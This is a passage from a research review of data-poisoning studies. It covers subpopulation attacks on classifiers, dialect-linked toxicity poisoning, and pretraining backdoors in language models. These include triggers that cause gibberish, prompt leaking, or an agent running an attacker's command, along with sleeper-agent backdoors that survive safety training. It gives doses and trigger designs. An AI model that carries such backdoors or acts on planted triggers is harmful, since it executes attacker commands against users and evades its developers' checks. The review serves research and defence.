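on test examples that the attacker has never seen. Collateral damage is the same difference for $F(x)=0$. The table gives both in percentage points for ClusterMatch with $\alpha=1$, using the largest model tested on each dataset.

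| Dataset and task | Clean accuracy | Target damage, worst group | Target damage, mean of five worst | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, objects in photographs | 86.3% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, gender from faces | 96.3% | 50.0 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| UCI Adult, income from census records | 83.7% | 37.5 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 91.3% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

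The worst CIFAR-10 result used 126 poisoned images alongside 25,000 clean ones (a poison rate of about 0.5%), and the worst UTKFace result used 29 alongside 7,000 (about 0.4%). The table covers only the worst-hit groups, and a typical cluster would lose less accuracy. Some groups are also very small. With FeatureMatch on UTKFace, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%, but the worst-group drop was exactly 40 points at all three poison rates, which suggests that the test set held only a few photographs of this group.

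The attack does more damage when the model represents the group as distinct. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the mean target damage across the five worst groups was 18.7 points when clusters were based on raw pixels and 32.7 when they were based on the network's last layer. When the attacker built the clusters with a different type of network from the developer's, the mean for the large CIFAR-10 model dropped from 61.6 points to 15.7. Jagielski and colleagues also tried an existing attack that aims at 30 specific images. With 500 poisoned images, it succeeded on 13.4% of its targets when they came from one cluster and on 7.2% when they were chosen at random from one class. Both sets had the same number of targets, so the difference must come from how similar the targets were to each other.

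### Why some learners cannot resist

Jagielski and colleagues model the data as $k$ non-overlapping subpopulations and prove that no locally dependent learner can resist this attack. A learner is locally dependent if it makes a single decision for each subpopulation based on that subpopulation's examples. Two kinds of learner work roughly like this: mixture models, which fit one component to each cluster and label the whole component, and nearest-neighbour learners, which copy the most common label among the training examples closest to the input.

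If $n$ training examples are divided among $k$ subpopulations, at least one subpopulation has no more than $n/k$ of them. An attacker can add an equal number of examples from that subpopulation with the opposite label, so that the training data contain at least as much evidence for the wrong label as for the right one. With 10,000 examples in 100 subpopulations, 100 poisoned examples are enough. Formally, for any such dataset there is an attack of at most $n/k$ examples after which every locally dependent learner has less than an even chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data.

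Automatic filtering can worsen the effect of poisoning. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with three groups of 20 points each and 30 poisoned points added to one of them. The filter deletes the examples that the current model fits worst. Since the model already fits the poisoned points, the filter deletes the genuine points in that group instead.

The theorem covers only defences that involve no human input. A developer who has a carefully checked validation set with enough examples of the group under attack can notice the errors. Deep networks also don't fit the assumption exactly. A strictly local learner would get a whole group wrong once false labels outnumbered true ones by two to one, but no group in the experiments fell to zero accuracy at $\alpha=2$.

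### Separability and resistance from clean data

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) investigated why some groups are much easier to poison than others. They attacked linear support vector machines, which divide two classes with a straight boundary. They measured difficulty by the smallest amount of poison, as a fraction of the clean dataset, that made the model misclassify half of the group. They used a stronger attack than label-flipping, choosing both the inputs and the labels to push the model towards a particular wrong boundary.

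The researchers generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets, varying the distance between the classes and the share of random labels, and attacked 12,317 clusters. Where the classes overlapped, almost every cluster was easy to poison, because many points lay so close to the boundary that a small shift in it was enough. In one such dataset, the hardest to poison of four illustrated clusters needed poison equal to 3.5% of the training set. In a well-separated dataset, the four illustrated clusters needed from just over 5% to just under 36%.

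The best predictor of difficulty was how much a model has to give up on clean data in order to get the group wrong. For a group $P$, clean data $S_c$ and clean model $h_c$, this is

$$g(P)=\min_{h:\,\mathrm{err}_P(h)\ge 1/2} L(h;S_c)-L(h_c;S_c)$$

where $L$ is the loss. (Rose and colleagues approximate the minimum by generating many candidate models.) A small $g$ means that a model can be wrong about the group without getting much else wrong, so the clean data offer little resistance to the poison. It is a measurable relative of Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity. A group surrounded by confidently classified neighbours has a large $g$, even if the group itself lies close to the boundary.

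Neither a group's size nor the clean model's accuracy or loss on it correlated strongly with how hard the group was to poison. The same was true of 2,736 groups in UCI Adult. Two of these groups consisted of women in clerical jobs and differed in only one field. They were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The attack took poison equal to 7% of the dataset for the women listed as "not in family", but 2% was enough for those listed as "unmarried".

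These difficulty figures depend on how good the attack was. For one group, Rose and colleagues needed 87 poisoned points with a well-chosen target boundary and 647 with a poor one. Linear models are also a special case because, unlike deep networks, they can't draw a separate boundary around a small pocket of data.

### Whether small groups are easy targets

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on models of different sizes. They defined groups by annotations and flipped the labels of existing examples, again in proportion to the size of the group. At $\alpha=2$, the largest models suffered more target damage than the smallest on all three datasets. The difference was 89% on UCI Adult, 45% on CivilComments (internet comments classified as toxic or not) and 22% on CelebA (photographs of celebrities classified by gender). They attribute this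 to a larger model's greater freedom to bend its boundary around one group, which brings it closer to the locally dependent learner of the impossibility result.

Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On a group of 314 non-toxic comments with the annotation "buddhist", the target damage was 2 points for the smallest model, BERT Tiny, and 82 for BERT Medium. On the largest groups, the poison made up so much of the training data that the attack succeeded against all the models, and their results differed by only one or two points.

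Average target damage to the smallest groups was only 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA, even at high poison rates. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on small annotated groups appear infeasible. This seems to contradict both the impossibility result, in which the smallest subpopulation is the easiest to attack, and the CIFAR-10 experiment, in which 126 images did severe damage to a cluster.

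The most likely explanation is that models often don't represent the members of a small annotated group as similar to one another. Jagielski and colleagues attacked clusters taken from a neural network's own representation, so the effect of a few false labels could spread to the whole cluster. People who share a hair colour and an age band may be scattered across that representation, in which case the false labels remain isolated exceptions. The differences between datasets support this. For a group making up 3% of the training set, damage in the largest models was up to 80 points on UCI Adult, where the inputs state the group's defining features directly, about 35 on CivilComments, where particular words reveal the group, and about 25 on CelebA, where the model has to infer the group from pixels.

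The answer also depends on how we measure the attacker's effort. Average damage on CivilComments at $\alpha=2$ was 48 points for the group of 314 comments and 79 points for one of 5,541. If these are training-set counts, the attacks flipped about 209 and 3,694 labels. The larger group was more vulnerable to the same proportion of false labels, but each flipped label did far more damage in the smaller one. An attacker limited to 200 false labels would therefore do more damage by choosing a small group, provided the model distinguishes it from the rest of the data.

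### Missing examples compared with wrong labels

In the attacks described so far, thin coverage matters because it lets an attacker outnumber the clean examples. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much harm missing examples do by themselves. In seven datasets, they either removed a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of its positive labels to negative, leaving the test data unchanged. They measured the gap in sensitivity (the true positive rate) between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The table gives this gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

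| Disadvantaged group and dataset | Unaltered data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Adult | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Unmarried people, Adult | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| African American defendants, COMPAS | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-Caucasian category, Crime | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Non-white people, Folktables | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| People aged 25 or under, German credit | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
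| Women, NIH chest X-rays | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| People with very dark skin, Fitzpatrick17k | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing the group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases. False labels usually did much more harm. For women in the Adult dataset, mislabelling a fifth of the positives did as much harm as deleting every woman from the training data. These results are consistent with Alloula and colleagues' finding that a model can often perform well on a group it has hardly trained on.

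The damage from false labels depended on *proxies*, input features that predict group membership. None of the tabular models received the protected attribute, but in Adult, Crime and the X-rays a classifier could recover it almost perfectly from the other inputs. Those datasets had the widest gaps when all positives were flipped. In COMPAS and Folktables the proxies were weak, and flipping labels made no significant difference to the gap. A model that can't distinguish the groups fits a single rule to all the labels, including the false ones, so in Folktables the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as well. Removing the strongest proxies from Adult reduced the effect of the false labels.

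Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when labels are slightly biased, leaving a group out of training may be better for it than including it, but the evidence is weak. With 20% of positives flipped, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of the eight cases, but the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for unmarried people in Adult. They also warn against treating their results as a reason to neglect inclusion. Most of these groups are large. Women make up about a third of Adult and almost half of the X-ray patients, so the experiments provide little evidence about a cluster containing 0.5% of the data.

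### Patient groups as targets

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) is a controlled medical study of this kind of attack, described as "undetectable" in the paper's title. The researchers relabelled chest X-rays showing pneumonia as "no finding" only for patients in one demographic group. They did this at seven rates, from 0% to 100% of the group's positive images, and trained a standard image network with five-fold cross-validation. They tested each model on an untouched test set from the original source and on two outside datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC. The outside data matter because a hospital that tests a model on labels from the same poisoned source could find it accurate.

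Ceccon and colleagues made much the same change to women's X-ray images across fourteen chest conditions, and their results give an idea of the scale of the harm. Flipping a fifth of the positive labels produced a gap of 9 points in true positive rate, and flipping all of them produced a gap of 48.

An attacker can also restrict a trigger to one group of patients. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* describes a backdoor in electronic health records whose trigger is a pattern of missing values. The researchers wanted it to work only for patients weighing over 80 kg, so they changed those patients' labels when the pattern was present. They also added the pattern to some lighter patients' records but kept the correct labels, so that the model would learn to ignore it for them. Without those records, the backdoor might have affected patients of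 any weight.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical attack in which an insider adds 250 images to a million-image training set, causing a model to miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. The errors resemble existing disparities in health care, so years pass before anyone looks for an attack. The subpopulation experiments don't establish that 250 images would be enough, because the amount of poison needed varied so much between groups. The delay is plausible, though, if a hospital has no trusted labels to compare with the model's predictions.

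Privacy research suggests that rare patients may be more exposed. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* reports that membership inference attacks, which determine whether a person's records were in the training data, are disproportionately successful against under-represented groups. This fits Feldman's argument that models have to memorise rare cases. The privacy study leaves open whether other attacks show the same disparity, and it can't be assumed for poisoning because the smallest groups in *Fragile Giants* were resistant.

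### Poison intended to make a model unfair

An attacker may want to widen the difference between two groups instead of harming just one. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, do this by making the label follow the protected attribute. They copy records from the advantaged group with a favourable label and records from the disadvantaged group with an unfavourable one. They use a stand-in model to choose records that don't yet follow this pattern, then retrain the model and repeat until the poison budget runs out. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, they prove that a version of this attack with unlimited poison eventually makes the prediction depend only on the group.

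In the main comparison, the attacker adds as much poison as there is clean data, so half of the training set is poisoned. Across three datasets and four types of model, the gap in error rates between men and women (the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates) grew by between 16 and 83 points, usually far more than with earlier attacks. But accuracy also fell in every case, by an average of about 27 points. At this poison rate, the attack does not preserve overall performance, although Chan and Tong describe it as doing so. On COMPAS with logistic regression, their attack widened the gap by 77 points and lowered accuracy by 28, while an earlier attack widened the gap by 67 points and lowered accuracy by 13.

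The disadvantaged group was about twice the size of the advantaged group in the German credit data, four times its size in COMPAS and almost equal to it in the third dataset, so it was not small either. An attack on fairness may succeed through the quantity of poisoned data alone, even when the training data has no gap in coverage.

### Poisoning linked to a dialect

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) applied the idea to text generation. They had a language model write prompts in African American Language and pair them with toxic replies based on ten racial stereotypes. They mixed these examples into an ordinary set of instructions and answers and fine-tuned small chat models on the mixture. An automatic classifier then scored the toxicity of the models' replies to prompts in African American Language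 and to the same prompts in standard American English. The table shows the scores for the Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, African American Language | 1B, standard English | 3B, African American Language | 3B, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
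| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With enough poison, replies to African American Language could become far more toxic than replies to standard English. We would expect this if the clean examples preserved the model's behaviour for standard English but did little for the dialect. But the scores vary erratically and have no margins of error. They also don't support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that the larger model is more vulnerable, since the smaller model had the higher score for the dialect at three of the six poison rates. The poison hardly affected a Qwen model except in one condition, and a Mistral model with 40 poisoned examples was almost as toxic in standard English (9.5) as in the dialect (10.8).

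Abbas and colleagues also didn't train a model on toxic replies to standard English prompts, so we can't tell whether the dialect's coverage in the training data made it easier to poison than standard English. The dialect prompts were a language model's imitation, which may be more uniform than real people's speech and so easier for a model to use as a cue.

They also asked GPT-4o to look for stereotypes in the replies, since polite language can still be racist. It found them in 72% of the larger Llama model's replies at the 5% poison rate. For Qwen, the figure was 34% with four poisoned examples and between 32% and 42% at every higher dose, but there was no clean baseline. The poisoned models also produced slurs that were absent from the poison, in reply to prompts that the original models had refused. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that the poison weakened the models' safeguards,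 though they cite earlier work in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards.

### From labelled benchmarks to web text

Label-flipping experiments establish cause well because researchers can compare the same model trained with and without the poison. They also resemble how developers build medical classifiers and toxicity filters, where each example has a label that a careless or malicious supplier can get wrong. Pretraining on web text has no separate labels to flip, so an attacker would have to write whole documents with false or harmful continuations. The attacker in *Fragile Giants* also edits existing records, whereas someone publishing web pages can normally only add new text.

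The training schedules also differ. Jagielski and colleagues' large image models made 12 passes over their data, and the pneumonia models made 100, so a false label had many chances to influence them. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times.

The biggest uncertainty is how much poison an attacker would need. At $\alpha=1$, the attacker adds one poisoned document for every clean one on the topic, which means 20 for a topic with 20 clean documents and a million for a topic with a million. If poisoning pretraining data required this ratio, obscure topics would be easy targets and popular ones would be practically safe. Neither Jagielski and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested this, because they always scaled the poison to the size of the group. The dialect experiment did use 200 poisoned examples with both 4,000 and 15,000 clean ones, but the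 results for the two Llama models moved in opposite directions. With the larger clean set, the toxicity score for African American Language rose from 23.8 to 66.1 in the smaller model and fell from 35.1 to 2.4 in the larger one.

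## Experiments that plant backdoors during language model pretraining

Unlike a subpopulation attack, a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in clean text has no clean examples to counteract it, so the number of poisoned documents it needs may not grow with the training set. Researchers have tested this by training language models from scratch on data that includes a small amount of poisoned text.

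Backdoor research grew rapidly from 2017, beginning with image classifiers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) repeats the basic method from that period, adding a small white square to the corner of some training images and giving them all the same wrong label. By 2020 researchers had planted backdoors in small language models, and they later did so in large ones during post-training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a Claude model to misbehave when given a cue and found that later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that this experiment used large amounts of malicious data in fine-tuning, after pretraining. It therefore did not show whether poisoned data collected from the web could have the same effect.

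Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1%. The poison imitated chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to prefer the better of two answers. Three of the four planted behaviours survived. One backdoor made the models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts when the trigger was present. Another made them repeat confidential instructions, and a third attack, which needed no trigger, biased their comparisons of products and facts. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. The gibberish attack still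 worked at a poison rate of 0.001%, but all the models had the same amount of training data, so these results can't separate the effect of the rate from that of the number of poisoned documents.

### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their proportion by holding the number fixed while the training set grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random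 positions. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 200 means that the tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 200 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text was noticeably worse.

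The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with either 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest model. If the attack had needed the same share of the training data for both models, the largest would have required about 5,400 documents.

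"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment tested only three doses of poisoned examples. The number needed was between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it could have grown by up to two and a half times undetected, while the clean data grew almost 22-fold. Model size and clean data also increased together, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden a dilution effect from the extra clean data. Strong dilution is unlikely, though, because the runs with half and double the usual data showed that a fourfold difference in clean text hardly changed the result for a model of the same size.

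In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Concentrating the poison made it less efficient. When whole batches consisted of poison, the model needed about four of them, or some 4,000 examples, to learn the backdoor. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the rule, and a batch provides only one update however much poison it contains. Poisoned documents scattered through a web crawl would be spread over many batches anyway.

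### Count and share

These results agree with Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the size of the clean dataset doesn't matter either. Clean text without the trigger does little to make a language model unlearn its response to the trigger. The theorem makes the results less surprising, but it doesn't explain them because it doesn't cover deep networks.

The same pattern appears in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The required number did depend on the training recipe. For the 1,000-example dataset, it fell from 90 to 20 after a 16-fold increase in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent in *SilentCall* and also found that the number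 of poisoned examples mattered and their share did not, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. The required number may therefore be roughly constant for a given behaviour and recipe but differ greatly across behaviours and recipes.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar check on an attack without a trigger. The researchers trained five models on about 40 tokens per parameter. The training data included added short texts that favoured one well-known company or product over a rival. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to new sentences favouring the same side. They report results by poison rate, but multiplying each rate by the size of the training set gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens. The table compares some of the models before post-training.

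| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Poison rate | Rise in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 280,000 | 709M | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | 18.7 |

The effect follows the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than the poisoning rate. At a rate of 0.001%, it ranges from 3.0 to 11.2 points, but the 65-million and 709-million-parameter models differ by less than two points when they have seen similar numbers of poisoned tokens. Clean text also discusses these companies, but it may rarely compare them directly, so there may have been little clean text that contradicted the poison on the question tested. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could overturn a fact that thousands of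 clean documents state outright.

For some purposes, the poisoned share of the corpus is still the natural quantity to use. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates this share to the loss of quality on clean text, and does not measure attack success. Random junk that makes up a millionth of a corpus would hardly affect average quality, but Souly and colleagues showed that about the same share of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

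### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

An agent, a language model whose output a program carries out as actions, can do more direct damage than a model that only produces gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks through a command line, first with SFT and DPO, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

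One trigger was a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it. The other was a type of file path that would occur naturally on a particular company's machines. The poison also had two designs. In one, each document imitated a dialogue in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. In the other, ordinary prose such as technical documentation stated as fact that the trigger calls for the command.

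The table gives attack success rates in per cent after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. "Any of 32" is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command, and "one" is the share of all attempts that did.

| Trigger and poison | 0.6B, any of 32 | 0.6B, one | 1.7B, any of 32 | 1.7B, one | 4B, any of 32 | 4B, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, stated rule | 13.1 | 0.7 | 51.9 | 10.9 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
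| Rare string, stated rule | 2.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary string, dialogues | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Rare string, dialogues | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the stated rule, success rose with model size for both triggers, although runs varied a lot. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the "any of 32" measure. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed between 87.9% and 96.7%. It did equally well on file paths that were in the poisoned data and paths that were not, so it had learned the general pattern.

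The backdoor usually became visible only after SFT. For the largest model with the ordinary string and the stated rule, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. Hu and colleagues attribute the low first figure to the base model's unfamiliarity with the chat format. In this case, clean post-training enabled the model to act on the poisoned rule.

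The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Unpoisoned models, one at each size, never produced the command on the test prompts. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a separate set of 300 command-line requests. On the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor, because the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model of the same size.

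The comparison between triggers is less reliable. Hu and colleagues added the rare string to unrelated tasks, from which they had excluded requests to download or install anything. The ordinary string, a file path, appeared in requests to set up a machine, where a command like the planted one is less out of place. This difference could account for part of the gap between 10.5% and 92.7%. They also don't report testing the poisoned models on the same setup requests without the file path, so we can't tell how much of the higher figure depends on the path.

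### One attempt and 32 attempts

If $p_j$ is the chance that a single attempt at prompt $j$ succeeds, the two measures for $J$ prompts are, on average,

$$\text{one}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_j,\qquad \text{any of 32}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[1-(1-p_j)^{32}\right]$$

The share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts is always at least as large as the success rate of single attempts, but how much larger depends on how the successes are distributed across prompts. With the rare string and the stated rule, the largest model succeeded in 1.8% of single attempts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would have had a success in 32 attempts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. The attack worked about one time in six on those prompts and never on the rest.

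Hu and colleagues prefer the "any of 32" figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This makes sense if the attacker doesn't mind which user is affected. But 32 attempts at one prompt differ from 32 encounters in different situations, particularly when success depends so much on the prompt. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a user who makes one request, and it is already alarming at 50.9% for the ordinary string.

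### Why a stated rule lasted longer

Hu and colleagues suggest that the imitated dialogues failed, despite resembling the way an agent is used, because they teach a pattern of response, which post-training then replaces. Clean SFT consists of many thousands of conversations in which an assistant responds sensibly to similar requests, and each one trains the model away from the planted pattern. A rule stated in prose is stored more like a fact about the world. Clean conversations teach the model how to use a command line but never contradict the supposed fact, so the model can still use it when choosing what to do.

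Format may also matter, because the attacker doesn't know which markers the developer will use to separate the turns of a conversation. The poisoned dialogues used 32 formats, all different from the final one. A rule stated in prose doesn't depend on any of these formats. Post-training covers the inputs where the dialogues planted their behaviour but doesn't address the false fact.

Hu and colleagues present this as a possible explanation and did not test the mechanism inside the models. The poisoned prose was also more varied, with 50 writing styles compared with 20 for the dialogues. Backdoors planted through imitated dialogues can survive post-training in other cases, as Zhang and colleagues found using only such dialogues. Producing gibberish or repeating a prompt may be simple enough to survive when taught this way.

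### Two different dose curves

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, always with the stated rule but with only one training run per setting. In the first three rows of the table, the 4-billion-parameter model has the same 100 billion training tokens. In the other rows, the training set grows with the model.

| Model and trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 | One |
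|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, rare string | 100B | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4B, rare string | 100B | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4B, rare string | 100B | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7B, rare string | 40B | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6B, rare string | 15B | 50,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.6B, rare string | 15B | 2,500 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 1.7B, ordinary string | 40B | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 0.6B, ordinary string | 15B | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.00% |
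| 4B, ordinary string | 100B | 250 | 0.0% | 0.00% |

Four more runs with 250 documents, covering both triggers at the two smaller sizes, also gave 0%. For the largest model, cutting the poison to a tenth reduced success from 20.0% to 0.8%. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the command appeared in about 22 of 32,000 attempts, spread across 14 of 1,000 prompts. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably remained.

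Results vary too much by chance between runs to give a precise dose curve. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, but none of its three runs with about ten times as many exceeded 9.4%, though those runs used a larger training set. The same 50,000 documents gave less than 1% at both other model sizes. The strongest combination, the largest model with the ordinary string, has no results between 250 documents (0%) and 500,000 (92.7%).

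The steep fall is consistent with the finding that count matters more than share. In the first three rows the clean data stay fixed, so count and share fall together and either could be responsible. Hu and colleagues do show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. Their documents were shorter than the 250 that were fully effective for Souly and colleagues, at roughly 200 tokens each against 1,680, but this isn't the main reason. Their 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than those 250.

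The planted behaviours differ greatly in what they require. Any stream of random tokens counts as gibberish, whereas the agent has to reproduce one exact command in a suitable place. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish immediately after pretraining, on passages similar to those in the poison, while the agents went through three stages of clean training before being tested on requests in an unfamiliar format. The measures also differ, since one is an average rise in perplexity and the other is a share of prompts, and a success threshold can hide differences between strong and weak backdoors.

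The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor's survival through post-training depends heavily on the behaviour it triggers. Their gibberish backdoor survived SFT and DPO at a poison rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, so survival doesn't necessarily require a large dose. After the same post-training, their attack on safety caused no measurable increase in unsafe answers, even at a hundred times that dose. Planting both gibberish and a command in the same models, with the same numbers of documents, and testing them at the same stages would settle much of the question, but nobody has done this yet.

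### What clean training removes

These results may mean that post-training removes a planted behaviour when the post-training examples contradict it. Safety training consists largely of refusals of harmful requests, and the failed safety backdoor was meant to prevent those refusals. Souly and colleagues found something similar when they trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced the attack success rate almost to zero, and in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 brought it below 30%. But these examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples so well.

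This reading doesn't explain everything. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, later training on large amounts of harmless, unrelated data almost completely removed the backdoor. In Pythia, further clean pretraining weakened the language switch only slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been arranged. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors also survived safety training. Models can evidently lose a backdoor through general drift as well as direct contradiction, but no one can yet predict how fast.

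Studies disagree on whether larger models retain more of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that larger agents did, and they expect models far beyond 4 billion parameters to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues, who planted biased comparisons, found that larger models retained less. At a poison rate of 0.1%, clean SFT left the 65-million-parameter model with about 40% of the original effect and the 1.3-billion-parameter model with about 14%, although the poison had affected both about equally before SFT. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the disagreement. For example, Graf and colleagues repeated only 40 short texts for each pair of rivals, whereas Hu and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of varied documents. Neither trend can be confidently extrapolated to commercial models.

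### Poison that never shows the planted behaviour

In all of these experiments, someone searching the training data could in principle find the trigger or the biased claim. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the data. The method was meant to protect dataset owners, who could prepare their data this way before publishing it and later check whether someone else's model had trained on it.

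The method uses the direction in which an example changes a model's parameters. For a secret prompt $x$ and response $y$, the researchers searched for a poisoned text $z$ that maximises

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x),\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\right)$$

A value near 1 means that training on $z$ moves the parameters in almost the same direction as training on the secret. The search needs a trained model, but the poison must then work on a different model that starts from new random parameters.

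The prompt and the response were both random sequences of tokens, so clean text was very unlikely to interfere. The researchers also decoded the prompt to text and encoded it again, because a random token sequence is often not the canonical tokenisation of its own text and would otherwise change when that text was tokenised for the model.

The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of them poisoned. The test for the secret was to count how many tokens of the response were among the model's most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20, so even a few hits are strong evidence. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of getting as many hits by chance was about $10^{-55}$.

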